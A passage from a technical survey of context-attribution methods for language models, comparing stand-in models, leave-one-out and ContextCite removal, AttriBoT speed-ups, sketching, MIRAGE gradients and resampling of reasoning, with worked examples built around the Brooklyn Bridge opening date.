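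Chance and noise don't explain these figures. To measure how much two models would agree without responding to a sentence's content, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where both models had given the same answers. The median r² was still 0.175, almost entirely because deleting the question pushes any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, which are the most relevant because citations point to passages, r² was 0.017 with shuffled scores and 0.404 with the real ones. To measure the effect of noise, they ran every model five more times and estimated that even the least repeatable pair could still reach 0.913.

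Missing data could affect the comparison with closed models. Their interfaces return scores for only the most likely tokens, so the score for "True" or "False" can be missing when the model is nearly certain of the other. Chlenski and colleagues excluded these cases. For pairs that include GPT-4.1, this typically removed the quarter of sentences on which the closed model was most confident.

Across a whole set of yes/no questions, models agree more on their answers than on their attributions, but this is partly because the questions fall into two clusters, yes and no. Two models that usually get the answer right will have correlated log-odds simply because they put most questions in the right cluster. Within a cluster, the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on attributions narrows, and even reverses.

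| Prompts | Median r², predictions | Median r², sentence attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is True | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is False | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Agreement on sentence attributions is moderate however the prompts are divided, staying between about 0.43 and 0.56 in every row. The figure for agreement on predictions mostly reflects whether the models agree on which answer is right, and is a poor guide to how far to trust a stand-in's attributions. It can still help in choosing between stand-ins, because ranking the 55 pairs by agreement on predictions gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement on attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

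Similar attention in two models is weak evidence that they use the same sources, so an open stand-in's attention weights may not show which sources the generating model used. These weights govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. Average attention hardly varied between the open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another model's deletion scores, with a median r² of 0.002. The second comparison is a little unfair because attention is never negative, whereas deleting a sentence can push the log-odds either way. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of the effect, average attention accounted for about 20% of the variation, and about 14% on passage sentences.

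This experiment does not test the unfamiliar-text argument. The prompt is set up for a one-word answer, "True" or "False", so no model has to continue from words that another model chose. The results are clear because the experiment isolates differences in what the models rely on, but using a stand-in to process a long answer it didn't write could introduce further errors that BoolQ cannot reveal.

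### When a stand-in finds the right sentence

A user can't tell from an average r² whether to trust a stand-in on a particular answer. Chlenski and colleagues studied this problem with Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in they had for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each prompt, they computed the "support" for Qwen's answer, which is the largest fall in the answer's log-odds when a single sentence is removed from the passage. The calculation uses only Qwen, so it can be done even when the generating model is closed.

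In the third of prompts with the highest support, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. On the high-support prompts, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Much of Qwen's success on these prompts therefore involves sentences that are easy to find anyway. Still, Qwen agreed with GPT-4o about as often as pairs of hosted models agreed with each other on the same prompts, which was 78% of the time.

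Qwen's confidence in its answer did not work as a guide. A model can be confident without depending on any one sentence, either because several sentences say the same thing or because it learned the answer in training. "False" answers were also harder to attribute because they often rest on something the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't reveal that. The stand-in answered "True" to between 82% and 86% of the high-support prompts.

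The results are worse for someone tracing an error. Chlenski and colleagues looked at high-support prompts that a closed model had answered wrongly. The two models' top sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the closed model, when Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but only 40% to 49% of the time when Qwen answered correctly. A stand-in that doesn't make the mistake can't show where it came from, and engineers often choose a stand-in for its accuracy.

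### A closer match within one model family

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) report much closer agreement in *AttriBoT*. They tried several ways to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out scores, which would otherwise require running Llama 3.1 70B dozens of times. One was to score its answers with smaller Llama models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and the scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88.

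These are values of r, and Chlenski and colleagues report r². The table puts both on both scales.

| Models and task | r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 70B, HotpotQA | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Llama 1B and 70B, HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Median of 13 same-family pairs, BoolQ | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Median of 42 cross-family pairs, BoolQ | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Most of the difference between the two groups' results must come from the task and the way each group scored it. Liu and colleagues stayed within one family, where the models share an architecture and training data, but family makes only a small difference on BoolQ. Chlenski and colleagues also paired Llama 3.1 8B with three larger Llamas, including the 70B model that Liu and colleagues used, and the median r² for those three pairs was 0.45.

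In HotpotQA, the answer is often a name or short phrase that appears in one or two of many sentences, and most of the other sentences come from irrelevant articles. Deleting the sentence with the name has a large effect in any model that reads the prompt, while deleting the others has almost none. One large score shared by both models can make their correlation high even if they disagree about every other sentence. For example, if one of 41 sentences scores 6 in both models, and the other 40 have unrelated scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is still about 0.91. A BoolQ passage has only a few sentences, nearly all on the subject of the question, so for the correlation to be high the models have to agree on how much each one counts for or against "True".

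A high correlation of this kind can still be useful for citing the source that mattered most, since that depends on agreement about the largest score. But even for that purpose, Liu and colleagues found that the 8B model's ten highest-scoring sources included only 85% of the sources that had unusually large effects in the 70B model. They also found that their approximations stayed closer to human annotations of the important sentences than to the 70B model's own scores. A small model may still find the sentences that contain the answer but fail to identify which ones the large model used.

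*AttriBoT* also provides some evidence on unfamiliar text, which BoolQ does not. The small models scored the response that the 70B model had written, so the correlation of 0.94 already includes any harm from unfamiliar wording, which can't have been severe there. However, the responses came from a model in the same family, trained on much the same data, in a task where answers tend to be short. A long answer from an unrelated closed model would be a much harder test. Qi and colleagues listed forced decoding through a smaller model as a question for future work, and *AttriBoT* settles it only for the easier case.

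### Training a stand-in on the generating model's answers

Instead of borrowing an existing model, one could build a stand-in to imitate the generating model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that return only text. The researchers collect prompts and the target model's responses, split both into sentences, and turn each sentence into a vector. They then train a network to assign each prompt-response pair a single number, called its energy, which is low when the two fit together.

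The network learns to give real pairs of prompt and response lower energy than two other kinds of pair. In the first kind, a person or another model wrote the response, which teaches the network the target model's style. The second kind combines part of one prompt with part of a response to another prompt, which teaches the network how responses depend on prompts. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given part of the response. Its training rewards selections that fit that part well and leave out only sentences that fit it badly, and penalizes selecting too many. Once trained, the second network needs no further access to the target model.

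This approach handles unfamiliar text better than ordinary forced decoding because it trains on the target's own responses. Differences in how the stand-in and the target rely on the sources are harder to remove. Rezaee and colleagues describe their attribution as observational, not causal. In the bridge example, Source A fits the answer "1883" whether the target copied the year or recalled it from training. A network that learns which sentences go with which answers will tend to select Source A either way. If the target recalled the year from training, the cited source would support the answer even though the target didn't use it.

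To tell the two cases apart, the network needs to learn what the target writes when Source A is missing. An optional training step provides some of this information. At intervals, Rezaee and colleagues send the target a prompt containing only the selected sentences and retrain the energy network on the new response. They added this step because shortened prompts differ from those in the original training data, but it also tests how the target responds when sentences are removed. They report that the step isn't necessary on standard benchmarks. It may still be the most valuable part of the method for anyone who wants to know about use and not just fit.

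### Same weights, full prompt, unedited answer

Forced decoding repeats the generating model's original computation only if it uses the same weights, the complete original prompt and the exact answer the model wrote.

A hosted model's weights can change while its name stays the same. When Chlenski and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite five times in a row, it returned identical outputs, but the sentence scores had a correlation of only 0.925 with scores they had collected about two months earlier. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.953 between repeat runs and 0.891 with the earlier run. They attribute the larger differences from the earlier scores to changes in the hosted models. The open models they ran themselves reproduced their scores exactly. An auditor who returns to a hosted model months after it gave advice may in effect be using a stand-in, though probably a very good one.

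The full prompt includes the system's instructions and every document in its original order. Qi and colleagues had the right model and documents but not the order, and could recover only about a quarter of the answers. Changing the prompt can also turn a model's own answer into text it would not have generated. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model given the preceding sentences translates a question into French as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", with a feminine "they". Without those sentences it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", which uses a masculine pronoun and a different word order. To measure the effect of the context, PECoRe forces the first version through the model with the context removed, so one of the two readings it compares comes from the model processing a sentence it would not have written.

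The output used for attribution has to be complete as well as unedited. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and every word of the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. If the provider withholds the reasoning, or a developer drops it before attribution, forced decoding processes the answer in a different context from the one in which the model generated it.

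Even a small edit to an answer can affect its attribution. To compare their method with citations that the model writes itself, Qi and colleagues asked two 7-billion-parameter models for answers with citation tags such as "[1]", removed the tags, and computed attributions for the remaining text. This made the comparison fair, because both methods attributed the same sentences. But after the first missing tag, the model was predicting each word from text that differed slightly from what it had written. A few missing brackets probably do little harm, though a tag may matter more than its length suggests, because it names a document and the next sentence may continue from that document. A simple fix is to leave the tags in the text during forced decoding and ignore their scores when adding up the result.

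## Measuring use by removing sources

Anyone with the generating model's weights, the full prompt and the unedited answer can measure use by removing sources and scoring the same answer again. The simplest version removes one source at a time. It misses sources that duplicate one another and is slow when the prompt is long, so researchers have developed methods that remove several sources at once and others that estimate the scores with less computation.

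### One source at a time

Let R be the answer, Q the question and C the context, which consists of the sources s₁ to s_d. The leave-one-out score of a source sᵢ is

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

The score is positive if the source made the answer more probable and negative if less probable, as a source with a different date might. The logarithms are natural, so a score of x means the answer was eˣ times as probable with the source as without it.

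Here are invented log-probabilities for "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883", from a model that remembers the date less well than the one in the first example:

| Sources in the prompt | Log-probability of the answer | Score of the missing source |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −2.0 | – |
| B and C | −6.0 | A: 4.0 |
| A and C | −2.1 | B: 0.1 |
| A and B | −2.0 | C: 0.0 |

The answer is about 55 times as probable with Source A as without it. Source B, which gives the start of construction, makes the answer about 10% more probable, perhaps just because it repeats the bridge's name. Source C, about the opera house, has no effect.

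### Duplicates and joint effects

Search systems often return the same text more than once, because websites reprint one another. Suppose the prompt also contains Source A2, a word-for-word copy of Source A. Again with invented numbers:

| Removed | Log-probability of the answer | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.0 | – |
| A | −2.05 | 0.05 |
| A2 | −2.05 | 0.05 |
| A and A2 | −6.0 | 4.0 |

When two copies of a source contain the date, removing either one alone gives it a score close to zero, because the other still supplies the date. Someone looking only at single removals would conclude that the model had answered from memory.

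The opposite happens when a claim needs two sources. To write that the bridge opened thirteen years after construction began, the model might need the opening date from Source A and the starting date from Source B. If removing either source causes a drop of 4.0, and removing both causes the same drop, each source gets a score of 4.0. Adding the two scores would then count that drop twice.

### ContextCite: removing random sets of sources

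ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues built, removes many sources at a time. It has five steps.

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random set of sources to keep, giving each source an even chance of staying in. Do this 32 times.
3. For each of the 32 shortened prompts, force the generating model through the original answer and record the answer's probability p.
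4. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. It has one weight per source, and the weights are the attribution scores.

The fit uses lasso, which penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This makes sense if an answer depends on only a few sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a source relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and found that even long contexts often had few relevant sources.

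Lasso is also the reason why 32 removals can be enough. An ordinary regression with 98 unknown weights needs at least 98 measurements. If only k of d sources matter, and the experimenter removes sources independently at random, a known result in statistics puts the number of measurements needed at the order of k log d. It therefore grows in proportion to the sources the model relied on, but only slowly with the length of the prompt. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica with 98 sentences of context, 32 removals picked out two sentences that together accounted for most of the answer. The same 32 runs can serve for every sentence of an answer, since each run returns a probability for every token. (For the three sources in the bridge example, random removal would be pointless. There are only eight possible sets, and one could run them all.)

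ContextCite handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does. Take Source A and its copy, ignore the small differences of 0.05, and fit a linear model to log-probabilities without the lasso penalty. Whenever A is present, the log-probability is −2.0. When A is absent, the copy is still there half the time, so the average is −4.0. The weight of A is the difference, 2.0, and the copy gets the same. The calculation for two sources that are both needed gives a surprising result:

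| | A and its copy (either is enough) | A and B (both needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall when only one is removed | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Fall when both are removed | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Linear weight of each | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The weights are identical. They show that both sources mattered, but not whether one alone would have been enough. Testing that requires removing each source separately and then both together.

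Adding more copies of Source A lowers the weight of each one further. With three copies, each gets a weight of 1.0. With five, each gets only 0.25, for a total of 1.25, although the model loses 4.0 when all five are removed. A random removal takes out all five copies only once in 32 times, so a batch of 32 removals has a 36% chance of never doing so. The fit would then show no effect from Source A. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few removals from the fit and checking whether the weights predict their results.

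Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added to the prompt. They would split the 4.0 equally, giving each of the five copies 0.8. But they are hard to estimate from a few runs. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values, ContextCite identified sources whose removal had larger effects, especially when the number of removals was small.

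### Cutting the cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the 32 runs can happen in parallel. Leave-one-out takes 51 runs for 50 sources. *AttriBoT* reduces that computation in several ways besides replacing the generating model with a smaller one.

One way to reduce the computation is to avoid repeating work. A language model computes a set of intermediate values for each token from that token and the ones before it. Deleting the fortieth of 50 sources therefore leaves the values for the first 39 unchanged, and a program that has stored them needs to process only what follows. When each source is deleted in turn, this saves about half of the arithmetic. In practice, Liu and colleagues got a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with the same scores apart from rounding errors.

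Another way to reduce computation is to score paragraphs before sentences. Suppose a prompt has ten paragraphs of five sentences each. Removing each paragraph in turn takes eleven runs, including one for the full prompt. Liu and colleagues then keep only the highest-scoring paragraphs, say two, join them into a short prompt, and remove their ten sentences one by one. That takes another eleven runs, but on a prompt a fifth as long. Together, the two steps take about a quarter of the computation of the 51 full-length runs needed to score every sentence directly.

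This shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B. The shortcut could still fail when sources are duplicated. If Source A and its copy are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score close to zero, and the method would discard both before scoring their sentences.

Pruning is similar, but a small model scores every source first, and the large model rescores only those ranked near the top. Keeping the top half retained about 90% of the sources with unusually large effects in the large model. If the small model ranks an important source too low, the large model never rescores it. The advantage over using the small model throughout is that the final scores come from the model that generated the answer.

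Together, these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster, reducing it to about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. Caching and paragraph scoring alone could not make it that much faster, so the fastest versions must also depend on small models and have the weaknesses that come from using them in place of the generating model.

### A guarantee, with conditions

None of these shortcuts comes with a proven limit on its error. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a different method. The method assigns each source a number from 0, where the source is fully present, to 1, where it is removed. Raising the number reduces how much other tokens attend to the source. At 1 the source has no influence, but the rest of the prompt keeps its original positions. The log-probability of the fixed answer is then a smooth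 function of all these numbers, which can be written as a Taylor series around the full prompt, with terms for its slope, its curvature and so on.

1. Compute the slope for every source at once with backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train the model.
2. Choose a random direction in which to turn all the dials together, and compute how the slopes change along it. This calculation, called a sketch, gives a rough estimate of the higher-order terms for every source.
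3. Repeat with new directions, discard the most extreme estimates for each source, and average the rest.
4. Pick the few sources with the most uncertain estimates, and measure their scores exactly by removing them.

The number of calls to the model grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, where ε is the error tolerance, and does not depend on the number of sources. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method limited to the same kinds of query can improve on this rate.

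The guarantee assumes a property called stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Together, the terms of order r can be no larger than α/4ʳ for some constant α. The guaranteed error is ε times α, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful if α is large for a particular model and prompt.

The method can also require many calls. With ε set to 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, the constants in the proof give about 19,500 calls, each requiring more computation than an ordinary run. Removing sources one by one would take less computation unless the prompt had more than about 19,500 sources, which in practice means scoring a very long prompt token by token. Such constants are usually higher than necessary, so the method may need far fewer calls.

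The experiment is too small to show whether the higher-order terms shrink as assumed. Liaw and colleagues used a model with one billion parameters and a prompt of twelve short news items, one of which contained the answer. They measured that item's score exactly and sketched the other eleven, using eight random directions in each trial. The higher-order terms did shrink over the four orders they measured, but they always kept the decisive item in the prompt, so they did not test removing the source most likely to break the assumption. They describe the experiments as "extremely minimal" and note that direct removal may be faster for a prompt of this size.

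Sketching and *AttriBoT* both approximate leave-one-out scores, so even perfect estimates would not solve the problem of duplicates. If the true score of each copy is 0.05, a perfect estimate would also be 0.05.

### When the model's own words hide a source

All of these methods keep the answer fixed while the sources change. To score one statement, they also keep everything the model wrote before it. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", and one of the sources gives the year of birth. Removing that source should lower the probability of the first sentence but may not affect the second, because the model can still work out the age from the first.

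This matters much more for models that reason before they answer. Suppose the model first writes "Source A says the bridge opened to traffic in May 1883, so the answer is 1883", and then answers. If we delete Source A but leave the reasoning in place, the model can still copy the year from the reasoning. The log-probability of the answer might go from −0.10 to −0.15, for a score of 0.05, even though the model took the year from Source A. Deleting the reasoning too doesn't fix this, because the answer also depended on the reasoning.

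Evidence from reasoning models suggests that this could happen often. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined three model families on four reasoning benchmarks and found that the probability of the final answer often settles abruptly, sometimes in a single reasoning step. Later steps mostly hedge or check the result and hardly change the answer. If the reasoning left in the prompt extends past that point, removing a source may have very little effect on the answer. The paper tested reasoning rather than answering from documents, where the answer may settle at a different stage.

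One alternative is to score the reasoning together with the answer. Source A's score then includes the fall in the probability of "1883" within the reasoning, but it also includes the fall for every other word there that Source A made more likely, including words unrelated to the date.

Another approach is to trace influence through the reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the reasoning at blank lines and attributes each step, and each part of the final answer, separately. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links prompt, reasoning and answer in a graph, so that a source can receive credit for an answer it influenced through an intermediate step. On one set of tests, the graph did better than direct attribution to the prompt in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The tests deleted sentences in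 order of importance and measured how quickly the output became less probable. However, they deleted each sentence by overwriting it with markers that normally signal the end of a text, and a prompt full of these markers is unusual input for the model.

Resampling avoids the problem by having the model generate its reasoning and answer from scratch, for example 100 times with the full prompt and 100 times with Source A removed. If 1883 appears in 96 of the answers with Source A and 30 of those without it, then Source A had a large effect, whether directly or through the reasoning. Because the model writes every word itself, the output also contains only text that it would generate.

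*Thought Branches* (2025) argues for resampling when studying which reasoning steps matter. Deleting a step from a fixed text can be misleading because a model that is free to continue may write the missing content again. The paper also warns against relying on correlation. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" nearly always precedes the answer "no", but it has almost no effect of its own because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

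The two approaches can give quite different results. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured the importance of sentences in 20 reasoning traces both by resampling and by blocking attention to one sentence at a time while keeping the text fixed. The average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The paper considers this support for resampling, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, but an average of 0.20 is too low for one method to be a good substitute for the other.

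Resampling takes much more compute than leave-one-out. With 50 sources, drawing 100 samples for each removal and 100 with every source present takes 5,100 complete answers, including reasoning, while leave-one-out takes 51 forced runs. Stopping each sample once the answer has settled could help a little, since the detectors in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* saved up to 35% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy. Small effects would still be hard to detect. With 100 samples on each side, the standard error of the difference can be as high as seven percentage points, so a source that changes the answer 5% of the time would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

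Like other tests with altered prompts, resampling can't show directly how the model reached the original answer. If the model takes the date from Source A but can recall it when Source A is missing, it will output 1883 either way.

### Altered prompts can be unfamiliar too

Deleting parts of the prompt may make it unfamiliar even to the model that generated the answer. The answer may then become less probable because the model has lost information or because the altered prompt is unfamiliar.

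Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be in image recognition. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each of a standard set of photographs with a constant colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the original network failed largely because the damaged images were unlike those it had been trained on.

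A smaller experiment with artificial data shows how this can mislead. Only four of sixteen inputs carried any information, and Hooker and colleagues removed inputs in the worst possible order, useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the useless inputs had been important, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed 75% of the inputs and started on the informative ones.

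They therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which retrains the model after each removal. They acknowledged that the retrained model is no longer the one they set out to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that ROAR is persistently biased toward blurry attributions.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but give a different reason. They argue that when part of a particular trained model's input is replaced and its output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. A model for which the altered input was familiar would be a different model. They object instead because people expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output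 also depends on things like the random numbers that set the model's initial parameters.

They illustrate this with a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. A word's importance is how much the model's output changes when a blank marker replaces the word. But the model never saw the marker in training, so its output for the marker is arbitrary. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "wonderful" a 95% chance of being positive, but one gives the marker 50% and the other gives it 90%. The importance of "wonderful" is then 45 percentage points in the first model and 5 in the second.

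It is less clear how far this applies to a language model with a document missing. Hooker and colleagues studied images and Hase and colleagues studied text classifiers, often with most of the input removed, whereas a prompt with two documents is as ordinary as one with three. But removing a document may change the reply the model would naturally give. If Source A is missing, a model instructed to answer only from the documents might reply, "The documents do not give the opening date". The fixed answer "1883" would then be improbable even if the model could have given the date without Source A. The score would correctly show that Source A affected what the model would write, but not that the year itself came from Source A.

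### Keeping the altered prompt ordinary

Removing random words makes a text ungrammatical, so the easiest precaution is to remove whole sentences or documents, which usually leaves the rest grammatical. Some indirect evidence suggests that larger units work better. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to single words, its linear model predicted the effects of removing them less accurately than it predicted the effects of removing sentences. They suggest that this is because words depend more strongly on one another, or because an answer may rely on many of them.

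Removing a sentence can still change the meaning of what is left. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole documents largely avoids this but makes attribution less precise. It can also leave small traces, such as a list of documents that jumps from 1 to 3. Liaw and colleagues instead block attention to a source, which leaves a gap in the token positions. Such gaps may not have occurred in the model's training.

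A second option is to replace the text with something natural. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for single tokens. They don't delete a token but average over all the tokens that could have stood in its place, giving each a weight according to how probable the model finds it in the rest of the prompt. The score of a token t is

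log p(R | prompt) − log Σ p(R | prompt with t′ in place of t) × p(t′ | rest of the prompt)

where the sum runs over every possible token t′. Because implausible replacements get almost no weight, the comparison stays close to text that the model expects. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, so there is little evidence yet on how well it works.

The method has two drawbacks for tracing sources. If a copy of Source A is still in the prompt, or if the model learned the date in training, the model will give "1883" a probability close to 1 as the missing token in Source A, and that token's score will be close to zero. Averaging over whole documents would also be impossible in practice, because nobody can list every document that could have appeared in a given place.

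A simpler form of replacement changes one fact and leaves the rest unchanged, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates and numbers. The prompt remains fluent, but changing Source A's date from 1883 to 1891 may lower the probability of "1883" more than removing Source A would, because the prompt now supports a different date. Abbas and colleagues also found that their results varied with how implausible the false date was, so a replacement has to be believable as well as grammatical.

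The most thorough remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and its correct label unchanged. This made the models much more robust to missing text and lowered their accuracy on normal text by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Training this way reduced the problem far more than choosing a better replacement for the removed text did.

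*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of altering the input and the model was trained on that kind of alteration or explicitly regularised for it. By this standard, methods that delete text from an ordinary model's prompt are invalid. The standard seems too strict for whole documents, since a model that answers from search results was probably trained on prompts with varying numbers of documents, including some prompts without the answer. It is more convincing for deleted words and blank markers.

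Training can't help with an answer that a model has already given, because the retrained model would be different from the one that gave the answer. A developer has to train the model this way before releasing it, and few people who need an attribution can ask for that.

But they can run a control on the model they have. In the bridge example, removing Source C left the answer's log-probability at −2.0, so having one source fewer did not by itself affect the answer. If removing any irrelevant source had lowered the log-probability by about 3.0, most of the 4.0 drop from removing Source A might have come from the removal itself rather than from the loss of what Source A said. The control should remove about as much text as the test does. ContextCite removes half of the sources at a time, and losing half of the text may affect the model even when losing one sentence does not.

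## Reading use from gradients, attention and hidden states

Removing sources causes problems mostly because it changes the prompt. Anyone with the generating model's weights can also examine what happens inside it on the original prompt. Researchers have tried to infer which sources the model used from its attention weights and from gradients, which measure how strongly an output would respond to a small change in an input. They have also used hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Researchers must interpret all of these signals before turning them into citations, and they usually check the interpretation by removing the sources.

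### MIRAGE, one token at a time

Qi and colleagues call their gradient method MIRAGE. It takes an answer that the model has already written and works in four steps.

1. Force the model through the answer twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once with all of them removed. At each position, compare the two probability distributions over the next token.
2. Keep the answer tokens at which the distributions differ most.
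3. For each of these, find the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. Then put the documents back and compute how strongly each document token affects the gap between the two tokens' probabilities.
4. Keep the document tokens with the highest scores and cite the documents they belong to. A sentence gets every document cited for any of its tokens.

The comparison in step 1 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the answer token at position i,

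mᵢ = Σ P(t | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) × log [P(t | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) / P(t | Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over every token t that could come next. The divergence is zero if the documents make no difference. Unlike a leave-one-out score, it takes in the whole distribution and not just the token the model wrote.

Suppose the model has written "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in" and is about to give the year. With invented probabilities, and all but two of the possible tokens lumped together:

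| Next token | With the documents | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1885 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.50) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.20), or about 0.85. Suppose the other five words have divergences of 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 and 0.05. Without human-labelled examples to set a cutoff, MIRAGE uses the mean plus one standard deviation. Here that is 0.17 + 0.31 = 0.48, so only "1883" passes.

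Without the documents, the model would have written "1885". Step 3 therefore takes the gap p(1883) − p(1885), which is 0.88 with the documents present, and computes its gradient with respect to each document token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model). The score of document token j is the length of that gradient:

aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ [p(1883) − p(1885)]‖

The contrast is meant to show why the model wrote one year rather than the other, so words that make a date likely without favouring either year should matter less.

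Suppose the highest scores are 0.41 for "1883" in Source A, 0.12 for "opened" in Source A, 0.09 for "1883" in Source C and 0.05 for "1870" in Source B. The three sources have 37 words in total, so the top 5% is about two words, both from Source A. Keeping the top three adds "1883" from Source C's sentence about the opera house, so MIRAGE cites Source C as well.

The uncalibrated cutoff in step 2 is relative, so "1883" would still pass if all six divergences were a hundredth as large. MIRAGE would then look for a document to cite even if the divergences were that small because the model had written the sentence almost entirely from memory. A cutoff calibrated on human labels avoids this.

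The scores in step 3 also have no sign, so MIRAGE could cite a document that pushed the model away from its answer. For example, if a fourth source gave the year as 1885, a small change to that token might strongly affect the gap. If the model would have written "1883" even without the documents, only less confidently, the two tokens in step 3 are the same and every document token gets a score of zero. An implementation then needs another target, such as the probability of "1883" alone.

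Step 1 uses an altered prompt, so it shares some of the weaknesses of removal. But duplicates don't affect it, because no copy is left in the prompt.

The procedure takes two forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model, and one backward pass for each answer token that meets the cutoff. Backward passes, which compute gradients, are slower and need more memory. If 30 tokens meet the cutoff, the procedure takes two forward and 30 backward passes regardless of how many sources the prompt holds, though each pass takes longer on a longer prompt.

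### MIRAGE on long answers

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with self-citation, in which the model cites documents as it writes, on ELI5, a dataset of questions that need answers several sentences long. They applied both methods to the same answers, which two models had written from five retrieved documents per question.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
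| Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE (top three) | 38.3 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE (top 5%) | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MIRAGE (top three) | 21.8 | 29.6 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MIRAGE (top 5%) | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

Recall measures whether the cited documents together entail the sentence, and unnecessary citations lower precision. MIRAGE gained mainly in recall. The two models had cited nothing for more than half of their sentences, and a sentence without a citation scores zero. With LLaMA 2, whether MIRAGE scored higher at all depended on the choice between the top three tokens and the top 5%. Both models date from 2023, and their developers had not trained them specifically to cite sources, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest.

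TRUE, the entailment model that accepted the alarm-code citation, graded the citations, so the figures measure whether the cited documents support the answer, not whether the model used them. In one case, Zephyr wrote "According to a source in Document", and MIRAGE cited a document because its label also contained the word "Document". TRUE rejected that citation.

When Qi and colleagues dropped the instruction to cite, MIRAGE's F1 with the top 5% fell to 34.1 for Zephyr and 20.6 for LLaMA 2, although the answers became slightly more accurate. They suspect that models follow the documents less closely when they aren't asked for citations. If so, part of the fall comes from a change in the answers rather than a failure of the method.

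### Why raw attention is unreliable

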